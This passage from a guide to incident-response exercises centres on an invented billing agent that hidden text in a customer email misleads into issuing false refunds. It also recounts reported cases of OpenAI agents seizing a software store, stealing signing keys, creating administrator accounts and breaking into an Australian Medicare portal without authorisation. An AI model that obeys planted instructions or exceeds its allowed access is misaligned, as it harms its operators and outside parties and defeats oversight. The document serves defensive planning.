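The inject at 17:30 tests whether a team settles on one explanation too early. The agent didn't read the email until 16:10, so the email can't have caused a query at 15:55, and players who find the email later still have to explain that query. They can do so by asking who owns the other machine. If they report a stolen key to the board before asking, they will have to withdraw the report because the credential was shared, and they will lose some of the directors' trust.

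After the 18:05 message, the firm has about 22 hours to save the supplier's record of the request in which the agent read the email, but most of those hours fall on Friday night and Saturday. The designer should replace the supplier's answer in the exercise with the one the company's real supplier gives when asked.

The offer at 18:25 is the hasty rebuild. It will sound helpful, since the agent has stopped and 60 customers need their licences. But if the players cancelled the key at 17:20 without copying the agent's reading record, the machine's memory holds the firm's only remaining evidence that the hidden text reached the agent, and a rebuild would erase it. The firm would still have the email in the mailbox and the refunds in the payment log, but it would depend on the supplier's copy to connect them. A customer could then argue that the agent had simply been badly set up.

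The players can avoid the loss by leaving the machine switched on, cutting its network connection and saving its memory. They don't need the machine for the renewals, because three people can finish those by hand before midnight if they start by 22:20. A new machine would not be safe yet anyway, because the email is still in the mailbox.

### What the board may be told, and how firmly

Management should give the directors a confidence level for each answer. It may be certain which agent acted but have no idea why, and calling the whole event "confirmed" would hide that. The levels below are suggestions for the exercise, with invented wording for the 18:10 briefing.

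| Confidence | Evidence required | What the board may be told |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Two independent records agree, at least one of them outside the agent's control, and nothing contradicts them | "The billing agent requested the false refunds." |
| Probable | Records support this explanation, and there is evidence against each rival | "Hidden text in a customer's email probably caused them." |
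| Possible | The explanation fits the facts, but so does another | "Somebody may also have used the agent's key on Tuesday." |
| Unknown | No record yet, or the records conflict | "We do not know whether other emails contain similar text." |

The players can call the email a "probable" cause only if they have checked when the agent read it and matched the account number. If they have only found the email, it is a possible cause. The Tuesday sign-in should come off the list as soon as somebody calls the employee who was working from home. For any statement, directors can ask which record supports it and what finding would change management's mind. They don't need technical knowledge to judge whether the answer is evasive.

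The board should also be careful with labels. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Actions that result from a planted instruction count as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The false refunds could therefore be a control incident if the agent invented the account number, but not if it copied it from the email. At 18:10 management can't yet be sure which happened, so the briefing should describe the false refunds without calling them a control incident. The same careful wording will help with any legal notice, which may have to go out before the cause is known.

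## Testing containment

If the players cancel the billing agent's key at 17:20, the agent keeps working until 18:20. Containing most agents takes several steps, and players who have completed only some of them may sincerely report that the agent has stopped while refunds are still going out. In its interim advice of 20 August 2026, the NCSC said a company should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. An exercise can show whether the players know every step needed to do this.

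### What each step leaves running

The table starts with the agent's own program and works outwards.

| Step | What it stops | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's program, or cut its machine off from the network | The agent's own requests | A thief using a copy of the key, or another copy of the agent |
| Cancel the credential | New sign-ins and new tokens | Requests made with a token issued earlier |
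| Cancel the access tokens, or wait for them to expire | Further requests to the firm's systems | Jobs those systems have already accepted |
| Clear the queued work | Waiting payments, notices and scheduled jobs | Other agents acting on what this agent told them |
| Stop or correct the agents it instructed | Further harm inside the firm | False entries and payments at other companies |
| Ask other companies to reverse the changes | The false entries themselves | Decisions people there have already made because of them |

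At 16:50 the players don't know whether hidden text has misled the billing agent or a thief has copied the key, so they need both of the first two steps. Cutting the agent's machine off from the network stops the agent at once but doesn't stop a thief. Cancelling the key stops both, but only after the last token has expired.

Cutting the network first also makes one of the scenario's choices easier, because the agent can take no more actions while the identity team copies the record of what it read. The players still accept the risk that a thief is also using the key. The machine should stay switched on to preserve its memory.

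Queued work is easy to forget because the agent is no longer involved. A payment system may still pay a refund it accepted before anyone cancelled the key. The approvals agent is a separate problem because it has its own key. If it keeps notes between tasks, it may have saved the false account number as a customer's current one, and would then send that customer's next genuine refund to the attacker.

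An agent can also leave behind a change that does harm later. In July, according to OpenAI, its agents replaced a trusted packaged program in an internal store with one of their own. Any machine that fetched the program afterwards would have run the agents' code, even if every agent had been switched off. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did so.

According to Professional Security, the NCSC advised companies in August to make it as easy as possible for others to see that an agent's activity comes from the company. If the billing agent labelled its entries, the bank could find all 100 false ones with one search.

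A suitable objective is for the players to state, within 30 minutes of the order to stop, what step they took at each layer, what it left running and how they checked. They fail if their only evidence is a screen showing the key as revoked.

### Why a cancelled key can go on working

An identity provider is the service that checks a program's key and issues its access tokens. Each token has an expiry time and usually a digital signature. Many systems check only the signature and the time, because asking the identity provider about every request would slow them down and make them fail whenever the provider failed. These systems accept a valid token until it expires, even if the key has been revoked.

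The number of actions an agent can take after the order is its rate per minute multiplied by the minutes left on its token. The billing agent takes three actions a minute, so a fresh 60-minute token allows 180, including 60 refunds worth about €120,000 and 60 false entries at the bank. If the agent renewed its token only once an hour and the order came at a random moment, the token would have 30 minutes left on average, enough for 90 actions. An eight-hour token would allow up to 1,440.

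Some systems check each token with the identity provider or receive a message when someone cancels one. This usually makes the delay much shorter, but a company may also have connected systems that do neither. The payment system might reject the billing agent's requests within a minute while the bank's portal keeps accepting the agent's notices for an hour.

Lifetimes and delays vary between providers, and customers can often change them. The designer should take the figures from the provider's current documentation, then ask an engineer what the company has set and whether cancelling the key also cancels the tokens or somebody has to do that separately. If nobody knows, the designer should assume that the tokens still work after the key is cancelled.

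Some tokens last too long for a team to rely on them expiring. On 9 July, three days after OpenAI rebuilt the software store that its agents had taken over, agents obtained one-year tokens from it. According to OpenAI's timeline, they did this anonymously, but later tried and failed to gain administrator rights the same way. An agent working at the billing agent's pace could take about 1.6 million actions before a one-year token expired.

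Cancelling tokens doesn't stop an attacker who can make new ones. On 13 July, OpenAI's agents stole the store's signing key, the secret that makes a token look genuine. Six days later, agents running on a different model found the key among files that the earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to make a new administrator token. They didn't need to keep any hidden access, because they could make another token whenever they wanted. The company then has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates the tokens of every legitimate program that relies on it. The players should know who can order the replacement and what would stop working as a result.

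### Stopping one agent, a class of agents or all of them

Stopping a single agent costs least and suits a problem that the evidence ties to that agent. Often the evidence at the start doesn't go that far. The players then have to choose a wider group, and the sensible group depends on what they suspect:

- If they suspect a planted instruction, they should stop every agent that reads the same mailbox or similar outside material.
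- If they suspect a stolen key, they should cut off everything that uses the key. At the invented firm this includes the weekly reporting program, which isn't an agent.
- If they suspect a faulty task, they should stop the agents that have the same orders, and perhaps those that run on the same version of the model.

Stopping all agents makes sense if nobody knows which group is affected, or if the agents have been passing instructions to one another. It is also the most disruptive choice, and it can end the harm without showing which agent caused it. The players may be able to stop every agent and then restart the ones they can clear, but they need to decide in advance what evidence would clear an agent.

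Grouping agents is useful only if someone can stop a whole group at once. OpenAI is building tools that halt test runs by type of work, type of agent or test task. An ordinary company may need only a list of its agents, with the key, model and outside material each one uses. The facilitator can ask which agents read external email and time how long the answer takes.

### When a stop is worth its cost

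Players often argue about whether an alert is real, when the more useful question is how likely it has to be before stopping makes sense. In an invented example, separate from the billing scenario, a stop would cost $80,000 in lost business whether or not the alert was real. If the alert was real, the stop would avert $1.6 million of harm. The company should stop the agent if the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the harm averted, is greater than the cost of stopping:

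chance × $1,600,000 > $80,000

A stop that costs $80,000 and would save $1.6 million if the alert is real breaks even when the chance of a real alert is 5%. If one in ten past alerts of this kind was real, the expected saving is $160,000 and the company should stop. If only one in fifty was real, the expected saving is $32,000, which is less than the stop costs.

People are often surprised that the agent should stop even when an alert is probably false, such as one with a 10% chance of being real. If a company follows this rule, most of its stops will be unnecessary. Stopping its agent for 20 alerts that each had a 5% chance of being real would cost $1.6 million and, on average, avert one incident of the same cost, and its staff would remember the 19 false alarms. Directors who approve the rule should expect this, or they will blame the next engineer who follows it.

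The calculation must count only the harm that stopping would avert, which can be much less than the total. If half of the $1.6 million in harm would occur before the last token expired, stopping would avert only $800,000 and the break-even chance would rise to 10%. Slow revocation therefore makes stopping less worthwhile. A narrower stop lowers the break-even chance. If holding only the suspicious refunds cost $4,000 and averted $1.2 million, the break-even chance would be about one in 300.

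The rule leaves out the option of waiting for more information. At the invented billing firm, ten more minutes of waiting cost about €20,000 in false refunds if the alert is real. A phone call to check the clerk's explanation about the price correction may be worth that, but a second meeting about the same explanation probably isn't.

The rule also doesn't account for who bears the loss. The firm can estimate its own lost revenue, but the bank, whose records are filling with false entries, has no say in that calculation. A company should include other people's losses in both figures. Some losses are still hard to put a figure on, such as the publication of private data, which can't be undone. The rule also treats a small chance of ruin like any other expected loss. A company that could not survive the larger loss should stop sooner than it would under the rule.

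The chance that the agent is compromised is usually a guess. A company with few past alerts can ask each player to write down an estimate before anyone speaks. If the estimates range from 2% to 60%, the players disagree about the evidence, and the facilitator can ask what would bring them closer. If every estimate is above 5%, the players don't need to keep debating, and someone should give the order to contain the agent.

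### Automatic stops and human judgement

Some containment has to happen before a person can make a decision. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* gives the example of a smart electricity grid that may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to keep failures from spreading. After the summer's incidents at AI laboratories, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned in a statement that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough. The NCSC also called for real-time oversight and clear response plans.

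An automatic stop can also cause an outage when there has been no attack. The billing firm's alert goes off when refunds reach four times the usual rate, and the genuine price correction that begins on Monday could easily produce the same increase. If the firm had a rule that cancelled the agent's key at every such alert, the licence renewals would fail that evening and customers would lose their software. An attacker who knew about the rule could also trigger it on purpose.

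In September the NCSC's Dave Chismon discussed this problem for cyber defence in general. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's observation that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the agency has a framework for rating the risk of each defensive action, so that companies can find the safest ones to automate. The safest actions often only advise a person rather than change a system. Chismon also says more research is needed on how to prove that an apparently low-risk action really is low-risk, for example by showing that a company knows every route its clients use to connect.

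Chismon is writing about defending networks, but a company that stops its own agent has the same difficulty, because it may not know everything that depends on the agent. This is consistent with the August advice, because a company can be able to stop an agent immediately without stopping it at every alert.

The least risky automatic step at the invented firm is to hold any refund to an account number that changed within the past day. A genuine customer who has just switched banks would have to wait until Monday for a refund. The hold would have caught all 130 false refunds without affecting the renewals, but it would not have stopped the false notices.

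Another option is to limit how fast the agent can act. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the NCSC's advice of 24 November on automated attack tools recommends rate limits for accounts, tokens and sessions. The advice concerns attacks from outside, but the method also works on a company's own agent. The false refunds go out once a minute, four times the usual rate. A cap at twice the usual rate would allow one every two minutes, so the attacker would receive about €130,000 by 18:20 instead of €260,000. The cap would slow the theft but not stop it, and it would have no effect on a thief who used the key less often than the cap allows.

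Instructions to the agent are a weaker protection. According to DIGIT, the August advice is that they should state when the agent must stop and seek human approval. This may help with an agent that would otherwise pursue its task too eagerly. But an attacker can plant an instruction to ignore the rule, so the hold and the cap need to be in a system the agent can't change.

Broader stops are better left to people who have a deadline to decide. OpenAI's new monitoring of its models' reasoning pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If those staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end test runs automatically if nobody answers the page.

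If OpenAI had applied the 30-minute rule to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, the pause would have been due at 12:33. According to OpenAI's timeline, the 956 secrets were read more than two hours later, at 14:43. Another company may need a shorter limit, since the billing agent would take 90 actions in half an hour.

The right balance also depends on how closely people already watch the agent. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the August advice as separating agents that only make suggestions, agents that act with a person's approval and agents that act alone. The more freely an agent acts, the stronger its controls need to be. The billing agent acts alone and is checked only by another agent, so nobody is watching when the alert arrives. It therefore needs the automatic hold more than an agent whose refunds must each be approved by a clerk.

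All of this assumes that someone has the authority to order the agent stopped. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC told organisations to decide who can stop an agent before deploying it. An escalation exercise can test whether they have done so.

### OpenAI's growing list

OpenAI's containment in July shows how hard it is to stop everything without a complete list. An administrator account that an agent created at 16:48 UTC on 19 July remained in place until 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the test runs.

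In the first hours of 20 July, the responders disabled 311 repositories, which are storage areas in the software store, because agents had used them to exchange messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and shut down six groups of programs agents had started. Later that day they blocked the test from running and cut the research environment's access to the store. They wiped and reinstalled machines they knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole cluster those machines belonged to.

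Staff reported that by 23 July they had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the intrusion. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family. OpenAI describes this checkpoint as "low-traffic" and doesn't report any harm from it.

A nearly complete list of accounts may not be enough. If the responders had found 21 of the 22, they would have removed 95% of them and still left one with administrator access. The checkpoint is a different kind of gap, because OpenAI itself had made it. It received little use, so a search for unusual traffic could easily have missed it.

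Few companies will have 311 repositories to check, but they may well have a test copy of an agent that somebody built and forgot, or an old version that still runs once a month. Before the exercise, the designer should ask an engineer to list every copy of the chosen agent and every account, key and scheduled job it has created. During the exercise, the players make their own list without seeing the engineer's. Anything missing from the players' list would have stayed active in a real incident. The engineer's list may also be incomplete, so it is good news if the players find something the engineer missed.

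### Injects for a stop that only appears to work

In the scenario, a colleague reports at 17:25 that the agent has stopped because its key shows as revoked. These additional invented injects test the other layers. The remarks in brackets are for the facilitator only.

| Time | Content | Recipient | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes after anybody stops the agent's program | The control panel shows the billing agent as "stopped". (Wrong: the server restarts any program that ends unexpectedly, and the panel is slow to update.) | On-call engineer | What would confirm the stop, and how can the engineer prevent a restart? |
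| 18:15 | A copy of the billing agent, built in March for testing, opens the billing mailbox with its own key. It has issued no refunds so far. | Identity team | Stop this copy only, or look for others first? |
| 18:22 | A customer in Turin reports a false refund notice that arrived a minute ago. (The agent sent it at 16:35 while the customer's system was offline, and a delivery queue kept retrying. Skip this if the players have cleared the queue.) | Head of billing | Is the agent still running, or only its work? |
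| 18:27 | A clerk issues a genuine refund by hand, and the money goes to the false account. (The approvals agent had saved the number. Skip this if the players have corrected its notes.) | Incident lead | Which other agent has to stop, and who must hear that the problem is not contained? |

The test copy at 18:15 is the most dangerous of these, because the email with the hidden text is still in the mailbox, where the copy can open it. A team that stops the copy within a minute avoids a second incident. If the players want to discuss whether the copy counts as the same agent, the facilitator can let the copy open the email.

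To check these reports, players need the payment log and the bank's records, not just a status screen. These records show whether new refunds and notices are still arriving. Someone other than the person who gave the order should check them, because people tend to accept evidence that their own order worked.

The players also have to decide how long an agent must be silent before they treat it as stopped. If an agent acts at random moments but at a steady average rate, there is about a 5% chance that it will stay silent for three times its average gap while still running. The billing agent acts every 20 seconds on average, so a minute without new entries is fairly good evidence that it has stopped. A test copy that handles two emails a day would have to stay silent for 36 hours to provide the same evidence. For an agent that slow, the players have to find the program and stop it directly.

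Failed attempts can mislead responders as much as no attempts at all. On 6 July, the day OpenAI brought its rebuilt software store online, three requests made through it for outside addresses failed. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet about 35 hours later, but in the meantime anyone who saw those failures could reasonably have concluded that the repair had worked.

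## Testing communication with partners

The bank can stop the false entries in its own portal by blocking the billing agent's account, without waiting for the agent's last access token to expire. If the bank blocked the account at 17:05, it would have 25 entries to correct instead of 100.

A suitable objective gives the players 15 minutes from when they learn that the agent has reached another company. In that time, a named person must speak to someone there who can act, and that contact must repeat back which account to block. The players fail if they have only sent an email.

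### Whom to call and what each needs

| Outside party | What it needs from the firm | What the firm needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies the agent reached, such as the bank | The account, the times and the entries to distrust | A block, and copies of the entries and logs |
| Payment provider | The refund references and the false account number | An attempt to recall the money |
| Identity or cloud provider | The identifiers of the key and tokens | Faster cancellation, and sign-in records |
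| Model supplier | The firm's account number and the time window | Saved request logs, and a suspension if necessary |
| Customers whose own keys the agent used | Which key, and what the agent did with it | A new key, which only the customer can issue |
| Police | A formal report, with the losses and the saved evidence | A case number and a named officer |
| Sector information-sharing group, through which companies in one industry exchange warnings | Signs of the attack that other members can search for | News of similar cases |

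The players should first call whoever can stop ongoing harm, which at the invented firm means the bank and the payment provider. They should call the model supplier next because it deletes its logs after 24 hours. The police and the sector group can usually wait until the evening.

The firm may also need the model supplier's help to read the evidence, because commercial models may refuse forensic questions, as they did at Hugging Face. A firm that can't run its own model should ask its supplier now whether it gives known investigators wider access and how long approval takes.

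### What a first call should contain

The bank can block the agent without knowing why it is misbehaving, but it needs the account name as it appears in the bank's own system, the credential's identifier, the network address the requests come from, the time window and a clear request. It also needs a contact it can verify, since an attacker could ask the bank to block a legitimate account.

The time window should start before the first known false entry, because investigators often find earlier ones. The caller should also name the time zone.

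Suppose that at 17:10 an engineer finds the bank's portal in the agent's log. The communications lead calls the bank and then sends this invented message:

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Please share this only with colleagues at the bank who need it. Since 16:40 today, Frankfurt time, our billing agent has posted refund notices to your portal that we believe are false. We have counted 30, and about one more arrives every minute. They come from the account billing-agent-01, credential identifier ending 7F3C, network address 192.0.2.15. Please block this account now and end its open sessions. Please keep the entries and your logs, but do not act on anything the account has posted today until we have checked it. We do not yet know the cause, whether the entries contain personal data, or whether anyone has used the credential from another address. To check that this message is genuine, please call our incident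 desk on the number in our contract. We will call you again at 17:40, even if we know nothing new.

The first line is a sharing mark, explained below. The message leaves out several things that players tend to add:

- The key itself. The identifier is enough for a search, and anyone who reads a message containing a working key could use it.
- The email with the hidden text, once somebody has found it. If the bank has an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, the text could mislead that too.
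- A request to delete the false entries. The bank should mark them as false and keep them as evidence.
- Any claim that the agent has stopped. The players will hear at 17:25 that it has, and that report is wrong.
- A return address in the billing mailbox. The billing agent reads that mailbox, and so could a thief who has its key.

The designer can test the players' own message by giving it and a sample of the bank's log to a colleague who has not been playing. The colleague then tries to find the false entries and the account to block. Each question the colleague has to ask would have required another call in a real incident.

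### The Medicare portal

A warning can take a long time to arrive when a company waits for the facts and then sends it to the wrong place, as an Australian case shows. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), it had difficulty getting the information and took unauthorised actions to reach non-public material on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal is separate from the systems that hold patients' claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

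Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament in November, show what happened next. The dates below are in Australian time and come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
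| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

The email came 84 days after 18 June, the US date. For the first 54 of those days, neither organisation seems to have known about the access, and for the next 29 only OpenAI did.

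The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address for cyber security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and had called the matter a "security vulnerability". A busy employee could easily have taken that for a report of a weakness nobody had exploited yet. OpenAI had contact with the Australian government at the highest level before it sent the warning. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister a week earlier, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news story.

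On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He said it had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" and that it should use all the right channels. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

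In September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that investigators would also examine why government systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). A rapid review by several government bodies produced 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings, so any conclusions about the missed intrusion are not public. One recommendation is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this contains no rule and no start date, although some news reports described it as a new duty.

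Telling one part of a government may not inform the rest. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator all heard nine days after the email. HeadTopics reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Players who say they have "told the authorities" should therefore have to name the office and the person they told.

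Partners may also need to contact the company, and this is easy to test. A few weeks before the exercise, with the head of security's agreement, the designer sends a message marked as a test to the company's public security address late on a Friday and records when a person reads it.

### Early warning and counsel's caution

Counsel will often want to wait before telling partners. A statement made in the first hour may be wrong, and the other side can quote it in a lawsuit years later. An insurance policy may forbid the company to admit liability without the insurer's consent. A partner may react to an early warning by cutting off a service that was working properly. The police sometimes ask a company to keep quiet to avoid alerting a suspect.

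The Medicare case gives counsel two good examples of early statements that were later contradicted. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which, according to A News, it said that the model had accessed internal files and credentials. The Australian government made a similar mistake. When it announced the breach, the deputy prime minister described the agents' activity on three other sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Days later, OpenAI apologised for unauthorised access at all four organisations.

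But OpenAI took at least 29 days to send its email, and the reassurance about credentials still turned out to be wrong. The delay also left Services Australia with an open weakness that it could have been repairing.

The case for warning a partner early is that it needs very little information to act. Services Australia needed to know which server the agent had entered, how and when, and OpenAI could probably have told it that in August. The case is even stronger for the false entries in the bank's portal, because the bank can already see whose account posted them, so the firm reveals almost nothing by admitting that the account is its own.

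Most of counsel's worries concern statements about the cause, about fault and about what did not happen. The draft message gives the bank the names, times and request it needs. The only statement in it likely to worry counsel is that the firm believes the notices are false. Counsel may prefer "we did not authorise these notices", which is just as useful to the bank. If counsel approves the template beforehand, the communications lead can fill in the details and send it without waiting for a lawyer. Anything about cause, fault or compensation should still go through counsel.

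The conflict is harder to resolve when the partner asks questions on the phone. Kwon gave a reasonable model for answering them when a committee member asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email. He said he did not believe so but would check. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI, Avustralya hükümetine yapay zeka tarafından hacklediğini bildiren maili*, Guardian Australia later reported that the security and legal teams had used AI for some of the wording and formatting, and that people had reviewed the text and sent it. Kwon's first impression appears to have been wrong, but he had said he would check, so he could still correct it.

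Australia may reduce the legal risk of early disclosure. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, though the details are not settled.

### Saying who may pass the warning on

A company will share more if it can limit where the information goes. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of marks that security teams use for this:

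- TLP:RED is for the named recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT is for people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- TLP:AMBER also allows the recipient to tell clients who need the information to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN is for the wider community, such as a sector group, but not for publication.
- TLP:CLEAR has no limit.

Nervous players tend to choose TLP:RED, but if the firm put that mark on its message to the bank's duty manager, he could not forward it to the engineer who has to block the account. TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets him do that. If an outside company runs the portal, the firm should add that the bank may tell that company too. The marks are a convention between sender and recipient, so they don't bind a court or release the bank from a duty to inform its regulator.

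The playbook that CISA developed through its AI exercises uses the same marks. CISA published it in January 2025 as a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, with checklists of what to report. The invented firm, based in New York, could use it to warn CISA, which can pass the warning on to other companies. The firm would still need to call the bank, and the playbook predates the agent incidents of 2026. In an exercise, the players can fill in its checklist at 17:30 using only what they know by then. If a field contains a guess, the facilitator can ask for the record behind it.

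### Bringing a partner into the exercise

CISA's exercises attracted an unusually strong group of participants. A participant from Cisco lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, the FBI and the National Security Agency among those at one exercise, and is convinced that such meetings build the trust people rely on in a real incident. This is one participant's impression, but it is plausible, because a duty manager will be more willing to block an account for someone they have met.

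An ordinary company can ask for much less. The designer picks one company whose systems the agent can write to and asks it to lend one person for half an hour. Both sides agree beforehand that every message will begin with the word "exercise", that all the data will be invented and that nobody will block a real account. They also agree who may see the results, because the exercise may expose the partner's weaknesses too. If that is too much, the communications lead can call the partner's emergency number at 17:35 on an ordinary Friday to find out who answers.

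If no partner will come, a member of the exercise staff can play the bank's duty manager. The actor should know only what the bank would know, and so should not learn about the hidden text, because he may steer the players towards it. By 17:35 the manager has seen 55 entries from a valid account and suspects somebody at the billing firm of fraud. He can block the account, but that would also stop genuine notices. He isn't sure that the caller works for the firm. He also knows that a clerk at the bank has already entered 12 of the false refunds in its accounts, but he mentions this only if somebody asks what the bank has done with the notices.

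These invented injects belong to the same Friday. The remarks in brackets are for the facilitator only.

| Time | Content | Recipient | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the first call to the bank | The duty manager will talk only after calling back on the number in his records. (It belongs to a salesman who left in May.) | Communications lead | Who else does the bank know at the firm, and who can vouch for the caller? |
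| Five minutes after the bank agrees to help | The bank's security team asks for the agent's key, to search its logs. (The identifier is enough.) | Identity team | What can the firm safely send? |
| 17:40 | The bank asks for written confirmation that no personal data is involved. (The copy that arrives at 17:45 contains some.) | Counsel | What can the firm truthfully say now? |
| 18:00 | A small customer in Porto writes to the firm's public security address that it has received false refund notices since 16:15. (Do not alert the players.) | Nobody in particular | None. Observers note when somebody reads it. |
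| 18:05 | A trade group offers to warn its 200 members. (Its bulletin goes to mailboxes that other companies' agents read.) | Communications lead | Which details would help the members, and which mark should they carry? |

The request at 17:40 is most likely to lead a helpful player into a mistake. "We have found no evidence of that" would be true even if nobody had looked, but the bank would reasonably assume somebody had. A better answer is that the firm has not yet examined the entries and will call back once it has read ten of them.

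## Testing legal disclosure

By 19:00 on Friday in the scenario, the billing firm has read ten of the 100 false entries in the bank's portal. Three contain the name and account number of a person at another customer, so counsel concludes that personal data has left the firm. On Sunday the directors decide that the event is material to investors. These two conclusions trigger different legal deadlines, and the firm's first deadline falls on Saturday, before the directors have met.

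A suitable objective is for counsel to list, by 19:30 on Friday, the laws that may apply. For each law, the list gives the trigger, the person authorised to declare it met and the deadline in Frankfurt time. The players fail if they use one deadline for every law, or if two people each expect the other to declare a trigger met.

### Who declares the trigger met

Four sets of rules matter most in this scenario. US-listed companies file Form 8-K to notify the public of important events, and its Item 1.05 covers cyber incidents. Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers reports to the regulator. NIS2 is an EU directive on cyber security, which each member state writes into its own law. DORA is the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial companies.

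| Law | Assumption that makes it apply | Trigger | Who declares it met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The firm files as a US domestic company | The firm determines that the incident is material | The officers or directors named in its policy |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The firm decides how and why it uses this data | It becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Counsel, advised by the data protection officer |
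| NIS2 | The firm runs its software as a cloud service, has its main EU office in Frankfurt and is not a small business | It becomes aware of a significant incident | Head of security, with counsel |
| DORA | The customer is a bank | The bank classifies the incident as major | The bank |

If the firm only handled the data on its customers' behalf, it would have to tell those customers without undue delay, and they would report to the regulator.

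The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets each company choose who determines materiality, but the determination must be made without unreasonable delay. A company delays unreasonably if it postpones a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or rewrites its response plan to slow the decision. The facilitator should therefore ask why the directors met on Sunday. If they could normally have held a call on Saturday morning, the company needs to justify the delay.

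The SEC refused to set a financial threshold for materiality. The false refunds total about €260,000, which may be small for a listed company, but harm to its reputation or customer relationships can also be material. Warning the bank on Friday doesn't in itself mean the company has found the incident material, so counsel can't use the SEC's rule as a reason to delay the call.

### Working out the deadlines

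The table assumes that the firm also recognises the incident as significant under NIS2 at 19:00 on Friday, that the bank classifies it as major at 20:00, and that the following week has no public holidays. The bank might reasonably decide that the incident isn't major, in which case it has no DORA report to make.

| Report | Starting point | Deadline, Frankfurt time |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's initial DORA notification | Classification, Friday 20:00 | Saturday 00:00 (4 hours) |
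| Firm's NIS2 early warning | Awareness, Friday 19:00 | Saturday 19:00 (24 hours) |
| Firm's GDPR notification | Awareness, Friday 19:00 | Monday 19:00 (72 hours) |
| Firm's NIS2 incident notification | Awareness, Friday 19:00 | Monday 19:00 (72 hours) |
| Bank's intermediate DORA report | Initial notification, if sent Saturday 00:00 | Tuesday 00:00 (72 hours) |
| Firm's Form 8-K | Materiality determination, Sunday | Thursday 23:30, which is 17:30 in New York (4 business days) |
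| Firm's final NIS2 report | Incident notification | One month later |
| Bank's final DORA report | Intermediate report | One month later |

WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2023) counts the first business day after the event as day one. Monday is therefore day one, and Thursday is day four. The deadline would also have been Thursday if the firm had made its determination on Friday evening, so it gains no filing time by waiting until Sunday.

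The Saturday early warning shows why someone must be able to file without the board. The warning needs few facts, mainly whether the firm suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries.

The bank's deadline depends partly on when the firm calls. A bank must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Suppose the bank became aware at 17:35 on Friday, when its duty manager called about the entries. If the firm mentions the personal data at 19:15, the bank can classify the incident that evening and has its full four hours. If the firm waits until 16:30 on Saturday and the bank classifies the incident at 17:00, it has only 35 minutes to notify the regulator. If the bank classifies the incident after the 24 hours have passed, it has four hours from classification.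 Some smaller financial companies may wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend, but banks can't for the first two reports.

The firm itself doesn't report under DORA. Its contract with the bank should oblige it to help with incidents, and may set a shorter deadline than any of these laws.

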